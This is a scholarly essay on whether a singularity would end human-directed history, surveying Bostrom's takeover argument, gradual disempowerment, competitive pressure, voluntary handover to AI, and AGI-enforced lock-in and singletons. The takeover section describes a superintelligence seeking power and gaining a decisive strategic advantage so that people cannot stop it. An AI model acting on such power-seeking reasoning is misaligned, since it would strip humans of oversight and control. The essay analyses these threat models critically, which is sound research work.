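Simon answers that such works merely take the old philosophy of history, in which history has a continuous direction, and extend it from humanity to everything. But he also calls it "legitimate" to tell a story in which posthumans are the next stage. He objects that this is too easy and draws attention away from whatever is new about posthumans. That is sensible advice to historians, but in giving it he retreats from the claim that no coherent story could contain both eras.

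Big history nevertheless gives little reason to think that history would remain about humans. We descend from fish, and a history of vertebrates includes both the first jaws and the French Revolution, but nobody regards the Revolution as an episode in the history of fish. Likewise, we could be only an early part of a long story that we share with posthumans. Simon could therefore be wrong about the single story and still be right that humans would no longer be its subject.

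It is also unclear how much the subject of a history can change and still be the same subject. Nobody who lived in France under Louis XIV is alive today, and its borders, language and government have all changed. We still call it one country because each generation overlapped with the next and passed on its memories, laws and quarrels. France would have no history if a subject had to stay exactly the same throughout. Posthumans might be connected to us by the same kind of overlap, and that may be enough to make their history part of ours.

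### Simon's later work

Simon has since loosened the connection between history and a lasting subject. In *Historical Futures*, Simon and Tamm (2021) use the term "disconnective futures" for prospects that people no longer see as connected to the past, including machine superintelligence and a society of brain emulations. They argue that these prospects do not fit Koselleck's account of historical time, which describes how people relate their experience to their expectations. Experience gives little idea of what to expect from such minds.

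Yet Simon and Tamm still call these futures "historical", because people imagine some transition from the past to them. They add that a disconnective future can bear some relation to the past and be compared with it. History in this sense requires change over time, but not a subject that survives the change. A singularity could therefore end the story of humanity and still be a historical event.

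The essay opened a four-year series of articles in the journal *History and Theory*. In the closing piece, *The Opening of Historical Futures*, Simon and Tamm (2024) reject the common idea that the future has closed. They argue that it stays open as long as different practices and debates project competing futures. Their argument applies to the world before a transition, while people are the ones competing, and gives no assurance about what follows. But it is a reason not to treat a complete break as settled. People can still debate and influence whether our successors would inherit human memories and institutions.

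Simon has also written about extinction. In *Utopia without us?* (2020), he responds to writers who find hope in the idea of nature recovering once humans are gone. He argues that a world without people cannot be a utopia, because human values would die out with the species, and that people who call it one are still judging the planet by human standards while claiming to have risen above them. He returned to the theme in the chapter *Utopias of Extinction* (2025).

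The 2020 essay is mostly about an Earth with nobody left to tell a story, whereas a world of posthumans would have storytellers, who might hold some of our values. Simon also writes in the essay that as long as one human survives, any story of the future will be about the fate of human characters or of humanity. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 argument. If the remark is right, posthumans who took the lead but left people alive would make the human story a minor one rather than end it.

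### Three kinds of successor

Simon's argument is weakest if the posthumans are our enhanced descendants, changed over many generations. Parents would bring up children somewhat different from themselves, and no generation would find itself in a different history from the one before. Bostrom's imagined 170-year-old could remember the human era. After ten thousand years the descendants might have very little in common with us, but we have little in common with the people who painted the Lascaux cave, and we count them as part of our history.

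The exception is a change that destroys the ability to inherit a past. The people Roden describes have lost language and the beliefs that depend on it, so they could not read our archives or even believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo.

Uploaded people would start with human memories. They might remember a childhood in Lagos and continue a dispute with a sister who had not been uploaded. Philosophers disagree about whether an upload is the same person as the original or only a copy, but a shared history can continue either way, since it outlasts all its members. The greater worry is how few people's memories might survive. Most of Hanson's emulations are copies of a few workers, so billions of minds could share a few hundred childhoods. Whole nations might have no emulation who remembered them. The history that continued would be human, but it would exclude far more people than the histories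 Crosby and Nandy criticised.

Simon's argument is strongest for AI with no human memories. If machines learned everything from their own experiments, without any human writing, and built a civilisation after the last people had died, they would descend from us only in the sense that we caused them. They might study human history to explain where they came from, much as we study geology to explain where coal came from.

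AI trained on human writing is a less clear case. Such a system could give as full an account of the French Revolution as any historian. It would have no memory of living through the Revolution, but neither does anyone in France today. The Revolution is part of French people's history partly because they live under laws that came out of it and still argue over what it stood for. Machines that kept human courts, debts and political arguments going might continue human history in a similar way. The link would be much weaker if they kept only the useful results, just as we divide the hour into sixty minutes, a practice that goes back to Babylonian arithmetic, without thinking of ourselves as Babylonians.

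## How humans could stop directing events

Even if posthuman history counted as a continuation of ours, humans might have no part in directing it. They could lose control in at least four ways. An AI could seize power suddenly. Institutions that no longer needed people could stop serving them. Competition could favour whatever spreads fastest. People could also willingly hand control to an AI they judged wiser than themselves.

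### Delegation and loss

People can let someone else make decisions and still be in control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It must also be possible for the outcome to be different, so a person who wants the sun to rise does not control the sunrise. By this definition, an air passenger who chooses a destination and gets there is in control without flying the plane. Control also has levels, and it is always held by a particular person or group. A city council that lets an AI run its buses gives up control of the timetable but still decides whether to charge fares. If the council dismisses its drivers, they may lose much more control than it does.

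Permanent human disempowerment is much worse than delegation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines it as a state in which humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. People might still be alive and prosperous in that state. Delegation does not amount to disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system they rely on, and institutions able to change the arrangement.

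A council that has contracted out its buses to an AI-run operator can take them back if it can cancel the contract and find people who know how to plan routes. If the last planner retired ten years ago and every other operator uses the same AI, the council has a legal right to cancel but no practical way to use it. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar decline in whole governments. Officials who seldom exercise judgement lose the ability to do so, and eventually people still vote and pass budgets but cannot challenge the machines' decisions. In Sahoo's simulation, this becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards, but those figures come from the model's assumptions and not from any real government.

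### Sudden takeover

The classic account of an AI seizing power is Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Its argument has five main steps.

1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. Its final goals differ from ours. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a brilliant machine might want only to make as many paperclips as possible.
3. It has reason to seek power, as a means to almost any such goal.
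4. It gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world.
5. It uses that lead, and people can no longer stop it.

Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) make a similar case more confidently in *The Problem*, written on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They think a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones. They expect that building one with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Their example of how fast machines can overtake people is the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. But politics lacks the fixed rules, clear winner and unlimited practice that Go offers.

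The second and third steps are plausible but not certain. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that whether a system seeks power depends on its objective and constraints, and deny that every capable AI must seek power or resist people who intervene. Good behaviour in a weak system does not settle the matter either, since a system with quite different goals might also cooperate while people could switch it off.

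Bostrom's argument is weakest at the fourth step. One system can pull far ahead of all others only if its abilities grow very quickly, and no published measurement shows that AI speeds up its own development enough for that. If rival systems stay close in ability, any that tried to take control would face opposition from the others as well as from humans. But humans could still lose control to several competing systems. In the late nineteenth century, Africans lost control of most of their continent to several competing European states, none of which dominated the world.

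A small group of people could also use an obedient AI to seize power. Humans would still direct events, but nearly everyone would have lost control to that group.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose control without any AI seeking power. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, partly because people influence them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human labour and thought, so they cannot neglect people too badly. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, this dependence ends, and votes and purchases lose some of their influence.

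The argument continues that where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively. Trouble in one system then worsens the others, as when rich firms influence the laws that govern them. Cultural ideas have always needed people to carry them, which somewhat limited how much they could harm those people, but machines could create ideas and pass them on among themselves. Eventually people might control too few resources to influence events, and perhaps too few to survive.

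### A state that stops living on wages

A hypothetical country raises 100 billion a year in tax, four-fifths of it from wages. Over twenty years, automated firms take over most of the work.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Total wages | 200 billion | 50 billion |
| Tax on wages, at 40% | 80 billion | 20 billion |
| Tax on firms | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| Total revenue | 100 billion | 200 billion |

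At first hardly anyone has reason to complain, because the government has twice as much money and pays generous benefits to people who have lost their jobs. But training workers now brings in less tax. Suppose a training programme costs 5 billion a year and raises wages by a tenth. It used to bring in an extra 8 billion in tax, and now it brings in 2 billion. A finance ministry interested only in revenue would once have funded the programme, but would now build power lines for data centres instead. Ministers may still fund it out of kindness or to win votes, but they no longer have a financial reason to.

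Bargaining power then shifts from workers to firms. A general strike that once threatened four-fifths of the state's revenue now threatens a tenth. A few firms supply the rest, and they can move to a neighbouring country with lower taxes. If a winter electricity shortage forces the government to choose between households and data centres, it can hardly risk offending the data centres' owners.

The state then automates its own offices, because machines draft rules and inspect accounts more cheaply than officials do. This removes people who might have refused an order. An automated police force would likewise have no officers who might side with a crowd out of sympathy. In the Russian revolution of February 1917, soldiers in Petrograd joined the crowds they had orders to suppress, and the tsar abdicated within days.

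Elections continue, and nobody seizes power or breaks a law. One party promises to double benefits by taxing the firms, but the treasury's AI correctly forecasts that the firms would leave, so voters end up choosing among programmes that the firms will tolerate. Some years later the neighbouring country cuts its taxes again. The government cuts benefits to compete, and people discover that they have almost nothing left to withhold in protest.

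This argument assumes that a state that no longer needs people will stop serving them, which is doubtful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. Defenders of the argument can reply that the state still needs the workers pensioners live among, who expect to grow old themselves. Nobody has yet seen a state in which hardly anyone's work matters.

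The nearest real cases are rentier states, which live on income from oil or minerals and which Kulveit and colleagues use for comparison. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that oil wealth makes countries less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), which followed countries over a much longer period, found no such effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it struck oil and has remained one, while the Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little say in government. So a state that doesn't need its people's taxes can still look after them, whether or not it lets them govern. But even an oil state needs human soldiers and officials, and an automated state might not.

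In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that stories of gradual disempowerment show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline, such as protest movements. People also react to what they expect, as when a rumour of bankruptcy causes a run on a sound bank, so they might revolt long before machines could do everything. In the imaginary country, workers could have gone on strike while they still supplied half the revenue. This would have been difficult because people have the most power early on, when benefits are rising and they have the least to protest about.

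### Owners and faithful delegates

People might stay in charge by owning the automated firms. Shareholders seldom know how a company makes its products, but they can compare its profits with those of other companies and dismiss its managers. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people could keep their shares and votes but lose the power these now give them. A child king may own the palace and command the army, but a regent runs both, and the king's title gives him power only as far as the regent respects it. Human owners could be in a weaker position than the king, who will grow up, because they might never catch up with their managers. Most people also own few shares or none, so even if owners kept control, a minority would be directing events for everyone else.

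Aligned AI systems could also act as faithful delegates. Each person might have a tireless AI lawyer, negotiator and political adviser designed to pursue only that person's goals. This could be enough to keep people in control by Chin and colleagues' definition, which requires that they can set goals and reliably achieve them, whether or not they control the machines.

Many of the most powerful AI systems would work for organisations. In an imaginary country where the treasury's AI serves the treasury and the firms' systems serve the firms, people lose influence because all of these systems do their jobs well. Kulveit and colleagues therefore do not think that aligning each system separately would solve the problem.

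Even people with personal delegates would be under pressure to let them act alone. If one person's negotiator asks permission at every step and a rival's does not, the rival's will close the deal first. People could still choose broad aims and enjoy the results, as a rich family does with excellent trustees. But they would be directing events only if they could change those aims and have the delegates follow.

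### Competition that favours whatever spreads

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) considers an extreme case of such competitive pressure. If selection favours the beings that put the most into growth, then leisure, kindness to less productive beings and anything else that slows growth become rare. The beings that grow fastest end up with most of the resources and so decide most of what happens.

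Small differences in growth rates are enough for one group of firms to dominate another over time. Suppose two groups of automated firms start at the same size. One reinvests everything and grows by 10 percent a year, while the other spends part of its income on human welfare and grows by 8 percent. The second group's share of the total falls to 14 percent after a century and about 1 percent after 250 years. If both groups grew at those rates every month instead of every year, its share would fall to about 1 percent in 21 years.

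Bostrom feared that much of what people value could disappear in this way. Art, humour and play presumably survived among our ancestors because they were useful, for instance in attracting mates, but they may not remain useful. He also imagined uploaded minds that replaced one mental function after another with specialised programs, until nobody was left to experience anything. He thought only a singleton could control such evolution in the long run.

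In a 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed whether kind competitors can keep up with ruthless ones. One hopeful reply is Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption", which holds that a kind competitor can copy whatever a ruthless one with similar resources does to gain influence. For example, generous firms could reinvest everything for 250 years and help people afterwards, but this would not help people who need food this year. The reply also fails if winning requires something a kind competitor would refuse to do, such as threatening to destroy everything.

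The argument from competition depends most on the assumption that nobody can regulate the competitors. Governments banned child labour even though it lowered factory owners' costs, and a ban applied to every competitor in the country. Rules between countries are harder to enforce, and Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist automation to lose out to those who do not. A shrinking share also matters more for control than for welfare. The generous firms in the example still grow enormously, so the people they support could be rich, unless the faster-growing firms can take what they have.

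### Willing handover

People might also give up control on purpose. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, moved to San Francisco in the autumn of 2026 and found this idea common among people close to AI. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), a man who builds AI at one of the big laboratories says that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI is not his preferred outcome, but that he sees no other once superintelligence exists. Others in the city consider such a "handover" one of the better possibilities.

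Scott Alexander defends a version of handover in *Against Against Handover* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Alexander distinguishes it from successionism, the view that AI should take humanity's place. Supporters of handover put human interests first and think that trustworthy AI rulers might serve those interests best. Alexander describes five arrangements, with names such as "Night Watchman" and "President Claude". In the one he calls "God", once people were convinced that an AI was fully aligned, they would ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the laboratories holds some version of the idea, though this seems to be an impression from conversations rather than a survey result.

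A handover requires people to build an AI wiser than themselves, become convinced that its values are good, agree to give it power, and then live with its decisions. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that the AI is benevolent, which is the main danger for those who hope for a good result. But people would stop directing events even if they were wrong about the AI's values. The weakest step in this account of how human control might end is people's agreement to give the AI power.

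Torres (2026) says in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want AI to take over, and that those who favour a handover have not thought hard about how it would happen. Torres cites no poll for the first claim, but Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, also calls the idea extremely unpopular with the public. A few companies or governments could still hand control to AI without asking everyone else, which for most people would amount to a takeover.

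The disagreement reached the heads of the AI companies in late November. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In the post quoted by Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up self-determination. Williams does not believe the denial, and cites more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Altman and Alexandr Wang of Meta have also warned against a handover or a loss of human control, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief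 denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

Rejecting a handover does not by itself keep people in charge. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the companies disavow the idea without having a better plan, and knows of only one alternative that is not at least as bad, which is not building superintelligence. Castro points out that whether machines should govern people is a different question from whether they should do more of people's work and decision-making. In the imaginary country, giving machines more work and decisions led to something close to government by machines, without anyone deciding that it should.

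Humans could hand decisions to an AI without giving them up permanently. Many parliaments let an independent central bank set interest rates, and they could take that power back by passing a law. An AI with a similar mandate might make many important decisions while people kept final authority. If people instead told an AI to arrange the world as it saw fit, they would regain power only if the AI chose to return it.

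### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to remain in control without drastic measures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet. New methods may appear quickly, but people have to turn them into products, and organisations have to change before the products make much difference. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's large effects will also take decades, and will come most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

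Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, because even a very capable system can affect the world only through the access it has. Firms also have commercial reasons not to deploy systems they cannot control. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and supervising it.

So far the economic effects of AI have been much as they predicted. AI has solved long-standing problems in mathematics, but its effects on total output and employment remain small. Some workplaces have changed much faster. Anthropic said its model Claude had written more than 90 percent of the company's code by September, according to The Straits Times.

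Slow diffusion would make a sudden takeover less likely, because a hostile system would find fewer factories and weapons under machine control. It would do less to prevent gradual disempowerment, which could take decades anyway. An organisation that pays people to check a machine's decisions will also be tempted to check fewer of them if the machine is nearly always right. Laws can prevent this. Airliners, for example, must still carry pilots although automatic systems do most of the flying, and few passengers object to paying for them.

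Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. The image fits a society that chooses alone. If its rivals have already adopted the technology, a society may still be able to refuse it, but would lose much more by doing so.

### Did humanity ever direct history?

Some writers think that humanity cannot lose control because it never had any, an objection that Chin and colleagues trace to a 2021 work by Lee. The objection has considerable merit. Humanity as a whole has no government and has hardly ever decided anything. In 1767 the philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". The first farmers wanted food and did not plan to found cities or empires. The rulers of Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia and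 the Ottoman Empire all took their countries into the First World War, and all four dynasties had lost their thrones by the end of 1922.

Even so, people have often achieved large goals they set themselves. An international campaign wiped out smallpox, whose last natural case occurred in 1977. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Control comes in degrees, so these successes count as some control over events, even though nobody directed the century as a whole.

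Events that nobody directed have also depended on human action. Prices fell when people stopped buying, and armies collapsed when enough soldiers went home. Being needed often gave people little protection. Slave owners needed the people they enslaved, yet treated them terribly for thousands of years. But enslaved people could at least slow their work, escape or rebel, and in Haiti they overthrew slavery.

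If humanity never directed history, a transition to posthumanity cannot take that power away. It could still end history's dependence on what people want and are willing to do. Markets, wars and drift would continue, but machines would do the buying, fighting and adapting, and human needs would no longer limit them. People would also lose the chance to direct history in the future. That chance seems to have grown. In 1350 no group of people could have agreed on a policy for the whole world, because nobody knew of all its parts.

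The objection also changes what a takeover or handover would mean. A singleton that seized power, or was given it, could direct history in a way no person or government has ever been able to, by setting goals for the entire world and reliably achieving them.

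## Whether the outcome would be permanent

Losing control is not always permanent. Most of the African countries that European states conquered in the late nineteenth century were independent again within a hundred years. Humans who lost control to machines might also regain it. Whether a singularity would permanently end human-centred history depends on whether anything could prevent them from doing so.

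### Four long-run patterns

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four patterns.

- *Extinction:* humanity dies out and nothing continues it.
- *Recurrent collapse:* civilisation falls, people rebuild it, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.
- *Plateau:* technology stops advancing before it fundamentally changes the human condition.
- *Posthumanity:* technology or wealth grows enough to change that condition radically, for instance by ending ageing.

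Bostrom argues that a plateau and recurrent collapse both become less likely the further ahead one looks. Both require civilisation to stay within a narrow band of development, and it has some chance of leaving that band each century. If that chance were 1 percent, civilisation would have a 37 percent chance of still being in the band after 10,000 years, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance after 100,000 years.

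Repeated collapse and a permanent plateau would also each need an unusual cause. Whatever kept destroying civilisation would have to bring down every advanced society, however well prepared, without ever killing everyone. For a plateau, something would have to stop anyone from ever going further. Further progress does not seem physically impossible, and if people could solve the problems one at a time, difficulty would only delay it. People might refuse to go further, but the refusal would have to bind every country and secret laboratory for tens of thousands of years. Bostrom adds that the surveillance or mind control needed to enforce such a refusal might itself create a posthuman condition.

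The calculation fails if the chance of leaving the band falls quickly enough towards zero. Bostrom therefore considers a plateau somewhat more likely than recurrent collapse, since a very stable government with powerful surveillance might choose to keep things as they are. He also thinks a posthuman civilisation could return to a human condition, though this too may become less likely with time.

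The same reasoning applies to who is in charge. If humans run a steady risk of losing control, they will eventually lose it, and if they survive the loss and have a steady chance of regaining control, they will eventually regain it. For either outcome to be permanent, the chance of change must fall towards zero.

### How lock-in could work

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the most detailed argument that AI could make an outcome permanent. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a feature of civilisation locked in once most of the uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run is gone. This can happen before the feature exists, just as a ball rolling into a valley is bound for the bottom while still high on the slope.

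Past rulers could not permanently control the future because they died, their heirs disagreed with them, their subjects rebelled or their neighbours invaded. The argument that these obstacles would no longer apply has four steps.

1. A computer can store goals exactly. A written constitution preserves only words, and later judges argue about what they meant. An AGI that understands a constitution and aims to uphold it preserves an interpreter as well, in as many identical copies as its makers want.
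2. The copies can check one another. Systems that govern for centuries will have to learn, and learning may change their aims. To guard against this, the original version can be reloaded to inspect the current ones.
3. The ruler need not die. Software does not age, and it can move to new machines when the old ones wear out.
4. A dominant power need not fear rivals. If it controls nearly all weapons and police, and these obey only the stored goals, nobody is left who could invade or rebel successfully.

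In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares the checking to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the American constitution means, instead of asking the Supreme Court. He also imagines a Stalin who could fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of his own mind. The population might not resent such a ruler, because a regime able to design new minds could make them approve of it.

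Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution of this kind could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. Their argument assumes that engineers know how to give an AGI complicated goals reliably, that most of the world's economic and military power supports the institution, and that the institution can defend itself. Even then, an outside force such as an alien civilisation might stop it, or its own goals might require it to stop.

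Copying protects goals against independent accidents much better than against faults that all the copies share. Suppose that ten copies are kept in ten different places, that each has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed in any year, and that the survivors replace every lost copy before the next year. If the accidents are independent, all ten will be destroyed in the same year only about once in a hundred billion billion years. But if the original has a mistaken interpretation of its constitution, or a weakness that a hacker can exploit, identical copies will have the same fault, and comparing them will not reveal it.

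Even supporters of the idea admit that the case for such extreme stability is thin. Holden Karnofsky believes this may be the most important century in history, partly because of lock-in, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his own main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

Rulers could extend their hold on power in stages rather than securing a million years at the outset. MacAskill describes a world government that secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, then uses those to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such terms add up to 10,230 years. If the government has a 10 percent chance of losing power in every term, its chance of lasting that long is 35 percent, and it will fall sooner or later. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves with each term, its chance of never falling is about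 81 percent. To have a chance of lasting forever, the government must therefore keep improving its security faster than new dangers appear, which no government has yet managed for long.

### A world with nobody outside

The fourth step of the lock-in argument is easiest to satisfy in a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order in which a single highest agency can prevent any threat to its own rule and control major features of its territory, such as taxes and borders.

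A dictator or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a democratic world republic. A singleton might not even have a government, if everyone shared one moral code and treated those who broke it worse than those who kept it. It could also contain many people and groups with conflicting aims, as a liberal state does. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

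Singletons matter for permanence because much political change comes from outside. A badly run country today may lose a war, its people may emigrate, and its reformers can point to a neighbour that does better. None of this can happen to a singleton, because it has no rivals or neighbours. Bostrom warns that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does too.

He nevertheless thinks a good singleton could solve problems that may otherwise be insoluble, such as arms races and competition that favours whatever spreads fastest. A singleton might therefore be the best protection for human authorship of history, or might end it for good, depending on whether humans or machines control the singleton.

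Bostrom considers it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the long growth of political units, from bands of hunters to nation states and international bodies. That is a trend in Popper's sense, and it could stop at any point. Technology may also work against the trend. Cryptography, for example, makes central control harder.

A singleton would not necessarily lock anything in, since a world republic could vote to dissolve itself. Lock-in is also possible without a singleton, because two powers could build machines that enforce a treaty between them if each could verify what the other's machines would do. Many powers could also survive side by side if defence became much easier than attack. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, but MacAskill suggests that a defensive advantage might last once people had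 made every important invention.

### Is this the most influential time?

If a lock-in is coming soon, people alive today have extraordinary influence. The philosopher Derek Parfit believed they do. In 1984 he wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He reasoned that humanity was gaining the power to transform or destroy itself before it had spread to other planets, and that if it survived this period, its descendants might fill the galaxy.

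In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argues that people today are probably not among the most influential who will ever live. He defines influence as how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly, a definition chosen to help altruists decide whether to spend their money now or invest it for their successors. At 5 percent a year, an investment grows about 17,000-fold in two centuries, so spending now is better only if current opportunities are exceptionally good.

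MacAskill begins with the prior, the probability one should assign before looking at any evidence. He treats each of us as a random draw from the relevant population. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the prior chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million.

Evidence can raise a low prior, but here it would have to be very strong. If one person in 100 million is truly influential, a test that always identifies that person but wrongly selects 1 percent of the others would select about a million people. For each person selected to have a 10 percent chance of being the influential one, the test could wrongly select only nine people, an error rate of about one in 11 million. MacAskill notes that a typical well-run medical trial with a just statistically significant result multiplies the odds of its hypothesis over the alternative by only about three. He doubts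 that informal arguments about the future deserve millions of times as much weight.

He also finds the conclusion "fishy". When people conclude that they live at the most important moment ever, the most likely explanation is that they have reasoned badly, just as a pack of cards dealt in perfect order probably wasn't shuffled. The Chinese statesman Li Si made a similar claim more than two thousand years ago, when he urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his rivals and called it "the one moment in 10,000 ages". His claim was more reasonable than it looks, because although the Qin dynasty fell within about fifteen years of its victory, the unified empire it created remained a model for Chinese rulers for two millennia.

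In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objects that MacAskill addresses a different claim from Parfit's. MacAskill's version assumes that a vast number of people will live in the future. If we knew that, we would have no reason to worry about extinction this century, whereas Parfit thought our time decisive because humanity might not survive it.

Allowing for extinction raises the prior. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that today's people, roughly 10 billion, are the last, and that otherwise there will be 100 trillion people. The chance of being among the top million is 1 in 10,000 in the small population and 1 in 100 million in the large one. The prior is the weighted average of these chances, about 1 in 100,000. Averaging the population sizes instead would give 90 trillion people and a mistaken prior of 1 in 90 million. Mogensen calculates that a 10 percent chance of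 extinction makes the prior at least thirteen orders of magnitude higher than in one of MacAskill's examples, which assumes a trillion trillion people.

Mogensen is right about the averaging, but nearly all of the larger figure comes from the case in which history is about to end. If history continues for a long time, the prior chance that we are among its most influential people is as small as before. The correction therefore supports Parfit's claim about extinction much more than it supports the claim that we are about to fix the values of a galactic civilisation.

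The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a different prior, under which people who live earlier are more likely to be influential. MacAskill replied that the results of this prior depend heavily on who is counted in the population, and that it would have implied that the most influential people were probably already dead.

MacAskill also argues that influence has grown as people have learned more. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, had no idea how long humanity might last, and considered slavery natural. Such a person would have done better to leave money to us, and we may do better to leave ours to people who know more. Mogensen replies that the argument depends on an unclear distinction between spending and investing. For example, MacAskill counts increasing the number of altruists as investment but seems to count changing a society's values as spending.

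MacAskill's definition of influence is too narrow for the question of permanence. He distinguishes being influential from being at a pivotal time, when events will shape the whole future whether or not anyone knows it. People with very little idea of how to do good could still start a lock-in by accident. So even if our ignorance shows that we are not influential, our time could still be pivotal.

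The best reason to think the present is unusual is how fast the economy is growing. MacAskill calculates that if the world economy grew at 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth this fast must therefore be brief in any long history, and a short period with many inventions is more likely than most to include a decisive one. He accepts this as a strong argument, though it does not show that this century is more unusual than the next few.

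He has since come to think a decisive invention soon is much more likely. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he had "really changed" his view of when human-level AI might arrive and now took seriously the possibility that it was three to five years away.

### Surviving and flourishing

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Societies would then face a series of hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons, AI-supported dictatorships, rights for digital minds and ownership of resources in space. Even if AI did not speed up its own development, MacAskill and Moorhouse would still expect something like a century's progress in a decade once AI could do much of human researchers' work.

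MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures*, also from 2025, examines what people should try to influence during such a period. He multiplies the chance of surviving the century without a catastrophe that destroys nearly all future value and the value of the future if we do survive. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill (2025) gives the example of an 80 percent chance of survival and a surviving future 10 percent as good as the best feasible one, so the expected value is 8 percent of the best. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 percent, while making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 percent.

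These numbers are only illustrative, and people disagree about what the best future would be. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill thinks that improving the future is probably harder than preventing a catastrophe, but he gives the two comparable priority because improving the future offers more to gain and fewer people are working on it. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, also rejects the assumption that nearly every future is either close to worthless or close to the best possible. If many futures fall in between, choices unrelated to survival could matter enormously.

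Aiming for a better future is worthwhile only if early choices can have lasting effects. MacAskill describes several ways they could, even without a world dictator. Parents and companies could design new minds to share their makers' moral views, so new generations would no longer bring moral change by seeing things afresh. People might also gain the power to edit their own beliefs. Believers could make themselves unable to doubt their religion, and party members could prove their loyalty by making it permanent. If these people also stayed alive and in power for thousands of years, beliefs they fixed in a moment of enthusiasm could shape politics for that long.

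Claims to property in space could also make the outcome permanent. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, whoever first claimed the solar system's resources could have about a billion times as much energy as Earth receives from sunlight. A country with a temporary lead in technology could outgrow every other country without using force. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If defence is easy at such distances, whoever reached a star system first might be able to keep it.

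*Persistent Path-Dependence* estimates that developments this century will remove about a third of the present variance in how good the long-run future could be, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This estimate is a personal judgement, but it is more moderate than the idea of a single decisive moment, since it leaves about two-thirds of the variance to later centuries.

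### Why early choices might fade

The usual objection to permanence is that the effects of present choices fade. If the effect of a decision halved every century, less than a thousandth of it would be left after a thousand years. Most laws, borders and ruling families have faded at least that completely. MacAskill answers that technology may remove causes of past change, such as death and invention. He compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably but still comes to rest. But he has not shown that history has stable states in which it could settle.

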